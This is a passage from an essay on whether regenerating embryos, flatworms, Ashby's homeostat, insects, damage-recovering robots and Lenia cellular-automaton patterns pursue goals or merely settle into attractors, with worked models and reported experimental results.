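$$\lambda = \frac{L}{\ln(c_0/\theta)}.$$

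The gradient now stretches with the tissue. If $\theta$ is a hundredth of $c_0$, the boundary at a tenth of $c_0$ lies exactly halfway along the tissue, whatever its length. Ben-Zvi and Barkai pointed out that this works like integral feedback, with the second chemical in the role of the heater setting. An embryo could therefore keep its proportions after losing half its cells using a mechanism no more sophisticated than a thermostat, though this doesn't show that sea urchins do it this way.

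The two experiments therefore concern different targets, since the newt's tubule keeps its absolute size and the sea urchin larva keeps its proportions. Neither keeps its number of cells. A test needs a more specific target than "the normal body", which can mean whichever of these features stayed the same.

### Tadpoles with misplaced faces

Cells can also be the right size and number but in the wrong places. In *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012) interfered with a pump that moves hydrogen ions out of cells in early clawed frog embryos, then measured the tadpoles' faces as they grew. The interference altered voltage, acidity and gene activity in the embryo and produced many kinds of facial defect. Some of these defects became more normal before the tadpoles turned into frogs.

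The organs of a face move and grow a lot during normal development. If each organ moved a fixed distance, an eye that began 3 units out of place would end up just as far out of place. An eye that ends up nearer its usual position must have moved differently from a normal one.

Kelly McLaughlin's laboratory repeated the work with other disturbances. Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, used three drugs and an injected molecule that hinders cartilage formation. They stained the facial cartilage at stage 45, when tadpoles begin to feed, and again at stage 49.

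| Treatment | Defects counted | Stage 45 | Stage 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | severe or moderate | 10% at most | 10% at most |
| Thioridazine | severe | over 60% | 13% |
| Ethanol | severe | 24% | 12% |
| Injected cartilage blocker | any noticeable | about 80% | 43% |
| ICI 118,551 | severe | 90–98% | 90–98% |

Thioridazine tadpoles also had nostrils more than 10 degrees out of line at stage 45 and less than 3 degrees out at stage 49.

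Growth alone could reduce the error somewhat, because a nostril that stays a fixed distance out of place is off by a smaller angle as the head gets bigger. To cut the error from 10 degrees to 3 this way, though, the head would have to grow to roughly three times its length. Pinet and colleagues also found more activity in two genes for enzymes that break down the material between cells, as expected if the tissue were being rebuilt.

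The correction has clear limits. ICI 118,551 left tadpoles with severely malformed or missing cartilage, and they did not make the missing pieces. In some thioridazine-treated tadpoles with two misshapen eyes, one eye improved greatly and the other did not. In tadpoles given the cartilage blocker, the angle of the right mouth corner moved closer to normal while the left one moved further from it. These results look more like several parts adjusting separately than one process regulating the whole face.

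Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, found a more troublesome exception in ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that causes facial defects that don't go away. At stage 45, one of the main cartilages was about as far from normal in ivermectin tadpoles as in thioridazine ones. By stage 49, it had recovered in the thioridazine group but worsened in the ivermectin group. The muscles followed much the same pattern. Each feature was measured in a single batch of animals, with 15 to 30 tadpoles per group, so the results need repeating.

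If the ivermectin result holds up, the shape of a tadpole's face at one moment doesn't determine its final shape. Something else about the tadpole must matter, and Jones and colleagues suspect the nerves, since tadpoles given thioridazine had too many nerve branches and those given ivermectin had too few. All three studies come from Tufts University in Massachusetts, where Levin also works, and repeating the work elsewhere would add more than testing another drug.

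The drug experiments pose another problem for using these tadpoles as evidence of agency. The embryos were back in clean water by about stage 26, long before the faces improved. The drugs moved the tissue into an unusual arrangement and were then removed, so this is closer to a change of state than a change of mechanism. Kosoy's objection to Flint, that recovering from a change of state requires only a basin of attraction, applies here.

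### Worms with two heads

Planarians are small flatworms that can regrow almost any part of their bodies. *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* (2012) notes that biologists have documented nearly every conceivable amputation and that most of the pieces grow into a complete worm. If a worm loses both ends, the middle piece grows a head at the front and a tail at the back.

A brief treatment can change this outcome permanently. Gap junctions are channels that let electric current and small molecules pass between neighbouring cells. When researchers cut *Dugesia japonica* and briefly blocked these channels with a drug, some worms grew a head at each end. According to *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* (2016), such worms still grow two heads when cut again in plain water, long after the drug has left their tissues. Ivermectin, given with enough chloride in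 the water, also produces two-headed worms, and a drug that shifts cell voltages in the opposite direction produces headless ones.

Octanol is the drug most often used to block the channels. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015) reports that washing the worm for a few hours leaves no detectable octanol in it, and that the drug does not alter its genetic sequence. That study used another species, *Girardia dorotocephala*, and the worms regrew heads shaped like those of other planarian species. But Tufts Now's *Biologists induce flatworms to grow heads and brains of other species* (2015) reports that the worms began remodelling some weeks after they had finished regenerating, and returned to their original head shape.

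So the same kind of treatment can have two different effects. A worm with a foreign head shape returns to its normal shape, but a worm with a second head behaves as if its target had changed.

A small model shows the difference. Let $y$ describe the worm's rear end, with $-1$ for a tail and $1$ for a head, and let $s$ be a setting stored somewhere in the tissue:

$$y' = s - y, \qquad s' = s - s^3.$$

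The setting $s$ has two stable values, $-1$ and $1$. In a normal worm, both $s$ and $y$ are at $-1$. Cutting the worm moves $y$, which then returns to $s$. If a drug pushes $s$ up to $-0.2$ and is then washed out, $s$ falls back to $-1$ and the worm keeps its tail. If the drug pushes $s$ to $0.2$, $s$ continues to $1$ after the washout. From then on every cut produces a head, even though the equations are unchanged, as are the worm's genes and water. In these terms the worm is retargetable, like a thermostat.

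Strictly speaking, the drug has only changed the state of a system that has two attractors, just as a push can move a marble over a ridge into another hollow. But nobody can change which hollow a marble will return to without moving the marble. If the worm has a separate setting for the body it rebuilds, it should be possible to change that setting without changing the body.

Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues reported something very like this in 2017. Their treatment produced two-headed worms and normal-looking ones in a constant ratio. The normal-looking worms had ordinary tissues, an ordinary spread of stem cells and normal activity in the main genes that mark head and tail. When the team cut these worms again in plain water, they split into two-headed and normal-looking worms in the same ratio as before. The team traced the difference to the pattern of voltages across the body, and altering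 the voltages could restore normal regeneration. (The simple model doesn't quite fit these worms. It would need a third stable setting, which a cut can tip towards two heads or leave where it was.)

This is the best evidence for a stored target in any of these animals, because the target had changed while the body had not. *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories* (2016) describes such effects as a kind of memory, in which tissues outside the brain record past events as lasting changes in their electrical circuits.

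In the 1940s and 1950s, before this research programme began, Marsh and Beams controlled which end of a planarian fragment became the head by applying electrical signals, according to *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism* (2012). But the worm may not store its target in voltages. In 2008 several laboratories found that silencing just the gene for the protein β-catenin also makes planarians grow heads where tails should be. Changing the voltages may be one of several ways to flip a chemical switch.

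A worm could repeatedly regrow two heads without a stored plan of its whole body. Suppose each bit of tissue retains only the direction towards the nearest head. In a two-headed worm, these directions point outwards from the middle, so if both heads are cut off, the tissue at each wound still points outwards and a head grows there. One could test this by cutting a piece entirely from one side of the middle, where all the directions agree. The piece should grow into an ordinary worm if only local direction matters, but into a two-headed worm if the tissue stores a two-headed plan. Durant's normal-looking worms are harder to explain by local direction, since the genes that mark head and tail looked normal in them.

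### Goals in the space of bodies

Levin, a developmental biologist, takes all these results as evidence that groups of cells pursue goals. Each possible arrangement of a body can be treated as a point in a space. On Levin's view, cells move the body through that space towards a target region, much as an animal moves towards food, and they can take a different route when something blocks the usual one. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) he writes that different molecular mechanisms can serve "the same large-scale goal", and calls this plasticity a hallmark of collective cognition.

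Levin's favourite example is Fankhauser's kidney tubule. He says the normal tubule has 8 to 10 cells around it, and when experimenters make the cells really huge, a single cell bends round on itself to form the tube. Fankhauser's 1945 paper describes larvae that arose spontaneously from untreated eggs, and it reports fewer and flatter cells but no tube formed by one cell. Wallingford's count for the normal tubule is also lower than Levin's, at five or six. Fankhauser was looking at slices 15 thousandths of a millimetre thick, in which the borders between cells were often indistinct, and he inferred the cells from their nuclei. A slice with only one nucleus may include a second cell whose nucleus lies outside the slice. Levin's argument doesn't require exactly one cell, but the single cell makes the story much more striking than the evidence in that paper does.

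The opposing view is that natural selection gave development deep attractors, and that saying the cells have a goal adds nothing to this explanation. The British biologist Conrad Waddington pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys, whose steep sides return it to its course after a disturbance. An embryo that could build a working body only when everything went perfectly would leave few descendants. Fankhauser remarks that abnormal chromosome numbers are surprisingly frequent in amphibians, so newts may well have had the chance to evolve a tolerance for them.

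Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, describes this reluctance to speak of goals as the prevailing attitude in biology, which tends to treat cells as sophisticated machines. He doubts that the usual alternative, Mayr's "evolved program", explains much either. When defined broadly enough to cover every case, it means only that organisms have goals and some means of reaching them, without specifying a chain of causes. Ball also discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who leaves open whether goals are real and asks only whether treating something as an agent helps us predict it. We can predict that a pigeon dropped from a tower will not fall like a cannonball because we assume that it doesn't want to hit the ground.

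Levin's view has some merit by that standard. It leads researchers to look for a setting they can change without editing genes, and the two-headed worms are the kind of result they would hope to find. But an engineer who thought of the worm as a thermostat would look for the same thing. The worms are evidence for a stored target rather than a bare attractor, but they don't favor describing the worm as having a goal over describing it as a controller.

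Selection can't be the whole explanation, though. It has presumably never favoured two-headed planarians, yet they keep their two-headed form through repeated cutting. A defender of attractors can reply that a system shaped by selection will have some attractors that selection never acted on. Bedau's theory has more trouble with this case, because the worm's tissues keep rebuilding the second head and it is hard to see whom that head benefits.

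### What would separate the two readings

In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Watson sets a more demanding standard for treating a whole as an agent beyond its parts. The parts of a system may pull against each other, and he measures the whole by how well it resolves these conflicts. This takes what he calls delayed gratification, accepting a worse condition for a while to reach a better one. The ability belongs to the whole only if it does not simply come from the parts or from how the system was built, so he looks for ways that experience has changed the relations between parts.

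The newt's tubule partly fits this. Its large cells are squeezed out of the shape they would otherwise have, though their nuclei seem to resist, and this lets the tube keep its size. But the newt could have inherited that arrangement ready-made, and nothing in Fankhauser's results suggests that the tissue went through a worse shape to reach a better one, or that it learned anything.

Watson's requirements suggest experiments. Both readings can explain a displaced eye that moves straight to its proper place, but an experimenter could put a small obstacle in its path. On the simplest attractor account, the eye would press against the obstacle, like James's filings against the card. The case for a goal would be much stronger if the tissue first moved the eye further from its place to get around the obstacle, and if the detour changed with the obstacle's position. It would be stronger still if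 tissue that had met an unfamiliar disturbance once dealt with it better the next time, within one animal's life. Two-headed worms retain the effects of a past disturbance but don't show this kind of improvement. Selection over generations could not explain such an improvement, although it could have produced the capacity to learn.

The ivermectin tadpoles are another test case. The drug may have damaged their means of detecting or correcting errors relative to a facial target, or it may have moved them into a different attractor basin. Restoring the missing nerve branches without touching the cartilage might show which explanation is right. If the face then began to improve from the shape it had reached, the target would have been there all along with nothing acting on it. Jones and colleagues plan the reverse experiment, interfering with nerves in tadpoles that normally correct themselves.

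It is unclear whether anything in the newts measures the size of an organ and acts on the result. Wallingford thought the flattened cells pointed to such a mechanism, but the morphogen account does not require one. *Ploidy and neuron size* leaves the question open even for the brain, where large cells may simply divide less or something may be tracking the size of the whole organ. It proposes grafting developing nervous tissue between frogs with different chromosome numbers and between species, to see whether the graft grows to the size it would have reached in the donor or to a size that suits the host.

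## Recovery from damage in a rewired machine, insects and walking robots

It is hard to tell how much of an embryo's recovery natural selection prepared in advance, but the builder of a machine knows what went into it. In 1948 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby demonstrated a machine he called the homeostat, which could regain its balance after he had rewired it, although nothing in it described the new wiring. The device stood in a mental hospital near Gloucester, and TIME's *Science* compared it to four storage batteries in a square, with a small magnet swinging like a compass needle over each.

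### Four needles and a stepping switch

The position of each magnet controls an electric current that flows to all four units, including its own. Coils in each unit turn the incoming currents into pushes on its magnet. That makes 16 connections, each with a strength and a direction. According to Strix Research's *Ashby Design for a Brain*, a rewriting of chapters from Ashby's 1952 book, the operator can set two values by hand for each connection, or 32 in all.

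The operator can also let a uniselector, a stepping switch used in telephone exchanges, set some of a unit's connections. The switch has 25 positions, each giving the connections different values, which Ashby took from a table of random numbers. It doesn't move while the needle stays within a fixed limit of the centre. If the needle passes that limit, the switch steps to its next position every few seconds until the needle is back inside. Four such switches have $25^4 = 390{,}625$ combinations.

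In one of Ashby's runs, which Strix Research retells, the operator reverses the connection from unit 2 to unit 3. The needles swing away from the centre, and a switch steps until the machine is stable again with the connection still reversed.

A simplified version with two needles shows why this works. Let $x$ and $y$ be the deflections of units 2 and 3, with

$$x' = -x + ay, \qquad y' = -y + bx.$$

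The operator controls $b$, the effect of unit 2 on unit 3, and the switch controls $a$, the effect of unit 3 on unit 2. A small push dies away if $ab$ is less than 1 and grows if $ab$ is more than 1.

With $a = -2$ and $b = 2$, $ab = -4$ and the needles settle. Reversing the connection makes $b = -2$, so $ab = 4$. A deflection now grows about 2.7-fold in each unit of time, so a deflection of 0.01 reaches a limit of 1 after about five units, and the switch steps. If the next position gives $a = -1$, $ab = 2$ and the needles still move outwards. If the position after that gives $a = 1.5$, $ab = -3$, the needles return to the centre, and the switch stops. With the switch locked at $a = -2$, the needles would have gone to the ends of their range and stayed there, so the homeostat passes the locking test.

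Reversing the connection doesn't move the resting point, whereas tilting a bowl does. The centre is still an equilibrium, but the needles no longer head for it, unlike the temperature in the newly insulated house, which the thermostat still brings to its setting. A thermostat wired to a cooler can't correct the mistake, but a homeostat in its place would try other connections until one warmed the room, if any of them did.

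### Ultrastability

Ashby called this kind of system ultrastable. A stable system returns to equilibrium after a push as long as its wiring suits its surroundings. An ultrastable system also has a slower process that changes the wiring whenever what Ashby called the essential variables leave their limits. He had in mind variables such as body temperature and blood sugar, which an animal must keep within limits to survive.

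Di Paolo (2006), in a lecture on the homeostat, describes such a system as a regulator that copes with one type of disturbance and can reorganise itself to become stable again under another. The two types correspond fairly closely to changes of state and changes of the rules. He adds that the distinction is somewhat ambiguous, because what counts as a variable and what counts as a parameter depends on the timescale. The position of the homeostat's switch, for example, is one of the machine's fixed rules over a few seconds but part of its state over several minutes.

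Kosoy complained that a system might merely have a separate provision for each condition its designer foresaw. The homeostat partly answers this. Ashby joined two of its magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, which the design didn't provide for, and the machine found settings that were stable with the fibre in place. It needs only one workable setting among the many it can reach and a way of detecting that the present one doesn't work, so it doesn't need a list of possible faults.

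The machine can even get better at handling a recurring disturbance, such as an operator repeatedly reversing the connection. When $b = 2$, the needles settle if $a$ is below 0.5, and when $b = -2$, they settle if $a$ is above −0.5. A setting of $a = 1.5$ therefore works only when $b = -2$, and fails when the connection is reversed again. A setting between −0.5 and 0.5 works in both cases, so once the switch lands on one, it never needs to move again. Watson wanted evidence that experience had changed the relations between a system's parts, and this machine provides a little of it.

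But the homeostat keeps its needles within a range rather than at exact values, like a household thermostat that switches on and off. With $a = -2$ and $b = 2$, a steady extra push of 1 on unit 2 leaves its needle at 0.2 and the other at 0.4. Both are inside the limits, so the switch doesn't move. The machine also does nothing unless something goes wrong. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter, who built robot tortoises in the same period, compared it to a cat by the fire that stirs only when disturbed, finds a comfortable position and goes back to sleep.

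### The cost of blind search

The switch does not favor more promising positions. This matters little with a few units, but with many it makes the search impractically slow. Suppose that half of each unit's settings are suitable and that all the units must be right at once. Four units need 16 tries on average. Twenty need about a million, which takes 12 days at one try per second, and 40 need about 35,000 years. If the units could settle one at a time, 40 would need only about 80 tries.

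*Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1956) records a proof that a system which accumulates adaptations must keep its learning parts separate. Ashby thought this proof better than the one in his book. An animal that scrambled everything it knew about climbing trees when it learned to catch mice could not build up skills. The random numbers on the switches don't provide this separation, so it must come from something else.

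Ashby later claimed more broadly that all isolated systems whose present state determines what they do next go towards equilibria that are exceptionally resistant to change. According to *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, part of this is an overstatement, since some chaotic systems wander over nearly all their possible states without settling. If the claim were true, the homeostat would be less interesting as a model of an agent, because a marble would be doing the same thing. The homeostat is distinctive because its rules change when a particular variable crosses a particular threshold.

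The limit stays the same in every successful run. If the operator sets it beyond the needle's range, the switch will never move, however unstable the machine becomes. If the limit is too tight, the switch will reject settings that would have worked well. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* allows that one may interpret the values the machine protects as its goal, but the operator chose them.

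### Insects that lose legs

Insects that lose legs change their gait without trying out several gaits first. A fast-walking cockroach moves the front and hind legs on one side together with the middle leg on the other, while the remaining three legs hold up the body. If it kept this tripod gait after losing both middle legs, it would lift both remaining legs on one side at once and topple over. Instead, it almost immediately starts moving its four remaining legs roughly in diagonal pairs, like a trotting horse. The zoologist Wolfgang von Buddenbrock described this change in stick insects in 1921.

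The change in gait after a stick insect loses most of its middle legs could come from a new plan in the brain or from reflexes in the legs. One experiment favours reflexes. When researchers fitted the stumps with small pegs so that they could bear weight again, the six-legged pattern returned, even though the insect was still missing most of both legs. The pegs had changed the load on the stumps, which suggests that sensors in each leg contribute directly to the timing of the steps.

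The biologist Holk Cruse and his colleagues have described how neighbouring legs influence each other in stick insects. For example, while one leg is in the air, the leg in front of it is less likely to lift. Otherwise, each leg runs its own stepping cycle, using its own position and load. If a leg is missing, its influence on its neighbours changes or disappears, and the others can fall into a different rhythm without any part of the insect choosing it. These rules may be incomplete. The builders of Walknet, a simulated insect based on them, added a hypothetical link between the hind and front legs to account for more of the biological data.

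In the invariance criterion's terms, the insect's stepping pattern changes while its ability to walk survives. The locking test gives a clear result, since an insect that kept its old pattern would fall over. But the insect doesn't search for a new pattern as the homeostat does. Its legs have no score to improve and no limit to cross. They follow rules that produce a workable gait with four legs as well as six, and evolution has had plenty of opportunity to make those rules workable, since insects often lose legs.

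Recovery can also be slower. Alexander Isakov and colleagues reported in 2016 that fruit flies that had lost a front leg at first veered away from the injured side, but lost this bias over time. Flies with mutations that impair proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and what forces act on them, recovered much less well. So the fly seems to need accurate information from its intact legs to compensate for the missing one. Reflexes may account for the new stepping pattern, but the gradual correction of the veering looks more like a response to feedback on how the walk is going.

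### A robot that works out its own shape

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson took the opposite approach to the insect's. Their four-legged robot had eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint and two tilt sensors. It started with no description of how its parts fitted together and worked one out from its own movements.

The robot makes an arbitrary movement and records the sensor readings. A program generates 15 candidate models of the body, with the parts attached in different ways, and improves them by random variation, keeping the versions that best reproduce the readings. It then looks for the movement for which the models' predictions differ most. If three models predict tilts of 5, 5 and 6 degrees for one movement and 2, 11 and 20 degrees for another, the robot learns more from the second, because the result will contradict at least two of the models.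 The robot makes the chosen movement, and the cycle repeats.

After 16 cycles the program uses the most accurate model to search in simulation for a motor pattern that moves the modelled body forwards, and the robot then walks with that pattern. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the readings no longer matched the model, so the robot resumed the cycle, arrived at a model with a shortened leg and generated a different gait.

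This process is much better guided than the homeostat's, because every movement the robot makes provides evidence about all 15 models, while a bad movement uses up one of the homeostat's attempts and gives it no information about what to try next. But the process was not very reliable. The program found the correct arrangement of parts in fewer than half of 30 trials, although it did better than versions that chose their movements at random.

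The program also relies on the robot's sensors being accurate. Suppose that a tilt sensor comes loose and reads 10 degrees too high. The readings will no longer match the old model, and the program will look for a crooked body that explains them. It might find one, and then plan a gait for a body the robot doesn't have. The program treats the sensor readings and the instruction to move forwards as fixed, and revises only its model of the robot's body.

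Lipson returned to the problem with Yuhang Hu and Jiong Lin in 2025. Their robot learns its body's shape and how it moves from a short video of itself, without a description of its joints from the designers. It can use the resulting model to plan movements, detect changes to its body and recover from damage. Its designers had to provide much less than those of the 2006 robot, but it depends on its camera as much as the earlier robot depended on its tilt sensors. If the camera image were distorted, the robot would have little basis for distinguishing that from a bent arm.

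### A robot with a map of gaits

A robot can also recover without finding out what is broken. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, gave a six-legged robot a large collection of gaits and a fast way to search it. The robot had 18 motors and used a depth camera to estimate its walking speed. Thirty-six numbers specified each gait, including how far each joint swung and when.

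Searching all 36 dimensions on a damaged robot would take too long. Cully and colleagues therefore sorted gaits by only six numbers, the share of time each leg spends on the ground. Each share could be 0, a quarter, a half, three quarters or 1, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ types of gait. Before the robot walked, a program called MAP-Elites searched in simulation for the fastest gait of each type. It repeatedly picked a stored gait, altered it at random, tested it, and kept the result if it was faster than the gait already stored for its type. After 40 million tests, which took about two weeks on one computer, the resulting map contained about 13,000 gaits.

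Damage makes many of the map's predictions wrong. The robot tries a promising gait, measures its speed, and uses the error to correct its predictions for similar gaits. If $P(\mathbf{x})$ is the speed that the map predicts for gait type $\mathbf{x}$, and the robot has measured a speed $m$ for type $\mathbf{c}$, the new prediction is, ignoring noise in the measurement,

$$\mu(\mathbf{x}) = P(\mathbf{x}) + k(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{c})\,\bigl(m - P(\mathbf{c})\bigr),$$

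where $k$ is a similarity that falls from 1 for identical types towards 0 for very different ones.

If the map predicts 0.32 metres per second for a gait and the damaged robot manages only 0.10, the predictions for other gaits fall too. The prediction for a similar gait ($k = 0.8$) falls from 0.31 to 0.13, while the prediction for a very different one ($k = 0.05$) falls only from 0.25 to 0.24, so the different gait now looks better. The method, Bayesian optimization, uses a statistical model of the measurements so far to decide what to measure next, and it also favours gaits whose speed is uncertain. The search ends when a measured speed exceeds 90 per cent of the best remaining prediction. If no prediction in the map is now above 0.25, a measured 0.23 is enough.

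The robot can abandon a whole family of poor gaits and try one from the other side of the map. In effect, it can cross a ridge that would keep a marble from reaching a lower hollow.

Cully and colleagues ran the search 40 times in each condition and compared the median speed with that of a standard hand-designed gait, in metres per second:

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | After the search |
|---|---|---|
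| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the search typically took 66 seconds and eight trials. For the robot with one missing leg, many of the good gaits hardly used that leg anyway. The same method got a robotic arm with eight joints to drop a ball into a bin under 14 kinds of damage, usually in less than 30 seconds. The method also found faster gaits than the hand-designed one on slopes, so it copes with some changes of environment as well as mechanism.

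Whether the hexapod keeps its target depends on how one states the target. If it is 0.32 metres per second, the robot misses it with every injury, and loses about a third of its speed with one leg gone. If it is any speed above 0.15, the median run meets it with every injury, although some runs with two missing legs were as slow as 0.12. "As fast as this body can go" is a target that changes with the damage, like "the lowest point" in a reshaped bowl. The robot could still miss it, for example by stopping at the 90 per cent mark, so this description is at least worth testing.

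The method depends on the body having many ways to walk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a successor, reset-free trial and error, which also computes a map in advance and relies on some of the intact robot's good policies still working after damage. According to the paper, this is mainly true of complex robots such as humanoids and machines with many legs. A two-wheeled robot that loses a wheel has no alternative gait to switch to.

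### Engine and object

Losing a leg damages the robot's body but leaves its search program intact. Flint's *The ground of optimization* uses the term "duality" for the separation between the part of a system that optimizes and the part it works on. A system is more dual the more clearly one can identify an engine of optimization within it. A robot carrying a vase is highly dual, because the robot is the engine and the vase is the object. A tree has almost no duality, since the growing tree is both engine and object.

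The essay argues that in many cases there is no fact about which part is the optimizer. Asking whether a person's liver is an optimizer is like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. The liver is complicated, and the person couldn't pursue anything without it, but that doesn't make it the part that does the pursuing.

The commenter took it as the mark of an optimizer that it tolerates changes to the object but is fragile to changes in the engine, and this holds for most machines. But Flint points out that some small changes to the engine redirect it instead of disabling it. If one sign were reversed in the code of the robot that brings a ball to the bottom of a valley, the robot might work just as hard to take the ball to the top.

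The three machines fit the pattern if one draws the engine narrowly. The homeostat can't recover from a reversed connection if its stepping switch is disconnected. Cully and colleagues removed parts of their algorithm one at a time to see what each contributed. Without the map, ordinary Bayesian optimization over the 36 numbers found no working gaits. But where the engine ends is again a choice. If the object is the robot's position on the floor, the engine includes the legs and survives serious damage to them. If the object is the gait, the legs are part of what the search has to work with, so damage to them isn't damage to the engine.

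The commenter's second thought was that a well-built AI system ought to survive the loss of a server or some corrupted data, which shows that fragility can't define an optimizer. An engineer can keep three copies of a program and let any two that agree overrule the third. The system is no less of an optimizer for this, and it might be more effective. Similarly, each of an insect's legs has its own controller, which seems to be one reason why losing a leg doesn't stop the others. It would be strange to count a cockroach as less of an agent than a hexapod robot because the cockroach's controllers are spread out.

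Duplication and reorganisation are different kinds of robustness, though. A spare server does exactly what the lost one did, whereas the gait-map robot has to discover a different way of walking that works. The locking test does not distinguish the two, because in both cases something changes and the outcome depends on that change.

### A goal or a protected score

Each of the three machines has a part that measures how well it is doing, and much of the rest can change until the score is good. The homeostat's score is whether it stays within its limits. The self-modelling robot compares predicted sensor readings with real ones, then ranks gaits by how far they move its model. The hexapod uses its speed, estimated from its camera. It is reasonable to doubt that recovery shows the machine has the goal its builders describe, since it may show only that they put the score somewhere the damage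 didn't reach.

If a fault corrupted the score, the robot would pursue the wrong result as competently as it had pursued the right one, as a thermostat with a faulty sensor does. Suppose the hexapod's camera overstates its speed by half, so that a limping gait of 0.20 metres per second reads as 0.30. If the best prediction in the map is 0.32, the search stops at that gait, because 0.30 is more than 90 per cent of 0.32 (0.288). If the fault reversed the direction of the reading, the robot would look for its fastest way of walking backwards.

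Di Paolo describes a more troubling robot, whose score doesn't include the outcome. The robot moves towards lights, and when its left and right light sensors are swapped, it eventually adapts and approaches lights again. It adapts because a neuron's connections become more changeable when its activity leaves a set range. Neuron activity is the essential variable, as in a homeostat. The robot both approaches lights and keeps its neurons within range because Di Paolo used artificial evolution to select robots that did both. An observer would see a firm preference for lights, but the robot's own adjustments serve to keep its neurons within range.

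This doesn't show that machines lack goals, because animals also rely on internal measures. Cully and colleagues compare their robot to an injured animal learning which limp hurts least. An animal that couldn't feel the pain would probably walk on the injured leg and make it worse, as people born without a sense of pain often do with damaged joints. If protecting a proxy ruled out having a goal, much of what animals do wouldn't count as goal-directed.

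A better test is whether the system treats what it measures as evidence about something else. Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf reported in 2006, for example, that desert ants judge how far they have walked by something like counting steps. They let ants walk 10 metres from the nest to food, then lengthened the ants' legs with stilts of pig bristle or shortened them to stumps. On the way home, the ants on stilts walked about 15 metres before looking for the nest, and the ants on stumps walked less than 6. Both groups could still walk, but the place they were heading for had moved.

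By the invariance criterion, the ants fail if their target is the spot where the nest should be. But when they saw no nest, they began running back and forth in search of it, which might well have got them home outside the experimenters' channel. An ant uses its step count to choose where to start looking, and it stops searching when it finds the nest. The hexapod stops searching when its camera gives a high enough number, even if the robot has barely moved.

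## Simulated patterns that repair themselves

Some computer simulations produce patterns that hold or rebuild their shape, although no part of the pattern measures that shape the way the hexapod's camera measures speed. Because the programmer has written down every rule, the result cannot come from a mechanism that biologists have yet to find. Levin, who takes the repair of embryos as evidence that cells pursue goals, co-authored the three main simulation studies discussed here.

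Two of them use cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update step by step according to the same rule, each using only the contents of nearby cells. Erasing part of a pattern is a change of state, because it changes the numbers on the grid. Altering the rule is a change of mechanism. Blocking off a region of the grid is a change of environment, because the pattern then moves differently near that region while the rule elsewhere stays the same.

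### Gliding patterns and blind regions

Bert Chan introduced Lenia, a cellular automaton with smoothly varying values, in 2019. Each cell holds a number between 0 and 1, and the grid wraps round at its edges. At every step a cell takes a weighted average $U$ of the cells around it, then grows or fades depending on that average:

$$U_t = K * A_t, \qquad A_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}\bigl(A_t + \Delta t\,G(U_t)\bigr).$$

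$A_t$ is the grid at step $t$. $K$ is a set of weights that depend only on distance and add up to 1, and the star means that each cell uses these weights to take its own average of the grid. $G$ turns the average into growth or decay, $\Delta t$ is the step size, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. If $\Delta t = 0.1$ and $G = -0.5$, a cell at 0.6 falls to 0.55. For some choices of $K$, $G$ and $\Delta t$, a small blob of active cells keeps its shape as it glides across the grid. Lenia researchers call such blobs creatures.

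In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Jesse Cool, Benedikt Hartl, Levin and Samantha Petti put blind regions in the way of four of these blobs. A cell near a blind region leaves the hidden part out of its average and gives the visible part more weight to make up for it:

$$U_t = \frac{K * \bigl(A_t(1-B)\bigr)}{K * (1-B)},$$

where $B$ is 1 in the blind region and 0 elsewhere. A blind region therefore differs from an empty one. Suppose that 30 per cent of a cell's weighted surroundings is empty and the rest adds up to 0.14. In the open, its average is 0.14. If the empty part is blind, the average becomes $0.14/0.7 = 0.20$, which may be enough to turn growth into decay.

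The team built ten environments with blind regions of different sizes, shapes and spacing. They started each blob at the centre of each environment, once for each of 360 headings, and ran it for 2,000 steps. They also placed a permanent three-by-three-cell blind patch at every active cell of each blob in turn.

| Blob | In the ten environments | With a small blind patch on its body |
|---|---|---|
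| O2u (the Orbium) | Turns away gradually; survives longest on average | Dies if the patch is at the centre of its front edge or in its core |
| K4s | Skirts the edge, then heads off; sometimes collapses into another shape and comes out backwards | Dies in a few places, which lie behind places that cause large turns |
| K6s | Often travels along the edge | Never dies, but sometimes changes form or grows without limit; turns only weakly |
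| S1s | Usually dies on contact | Dies if the patch is almost anywhere along its front |

To decide whether a blob had recovered, the team used a measure that ignores its position and orientation. They sorted the values of all active cells from highest to lowest, then defined the distance between two such lists as the average difference between matching entries. For example, the lists 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 differ by 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so their distance is 0.1. From 5,400 snapshots of each undisturbed blob, the team computed a typical list and the furthest any snapshot strayed from it. They counted a disturbed blob as recovered once its average distance from the typical list over five steps was back within that range. The measure would treat different arrangements of the same values as identical, but the team found that it reliably distinguished an intact blob from a dead, exploded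 or transformed one.

The large turns occurred only in recoveries that took a long time and distorted the blob badly. Many long, distorted recoveries produced hardly any turn, so distortion seems necessary but not sufficient. The patches that caused the largest turns lay next to the patches that killed the blob. Cool and colleagues infer that a blob turns sharply when a disturbance pushes it close to the edge of its basin of attraction, and dies when a slightly different disturbance pushes it past that edge.

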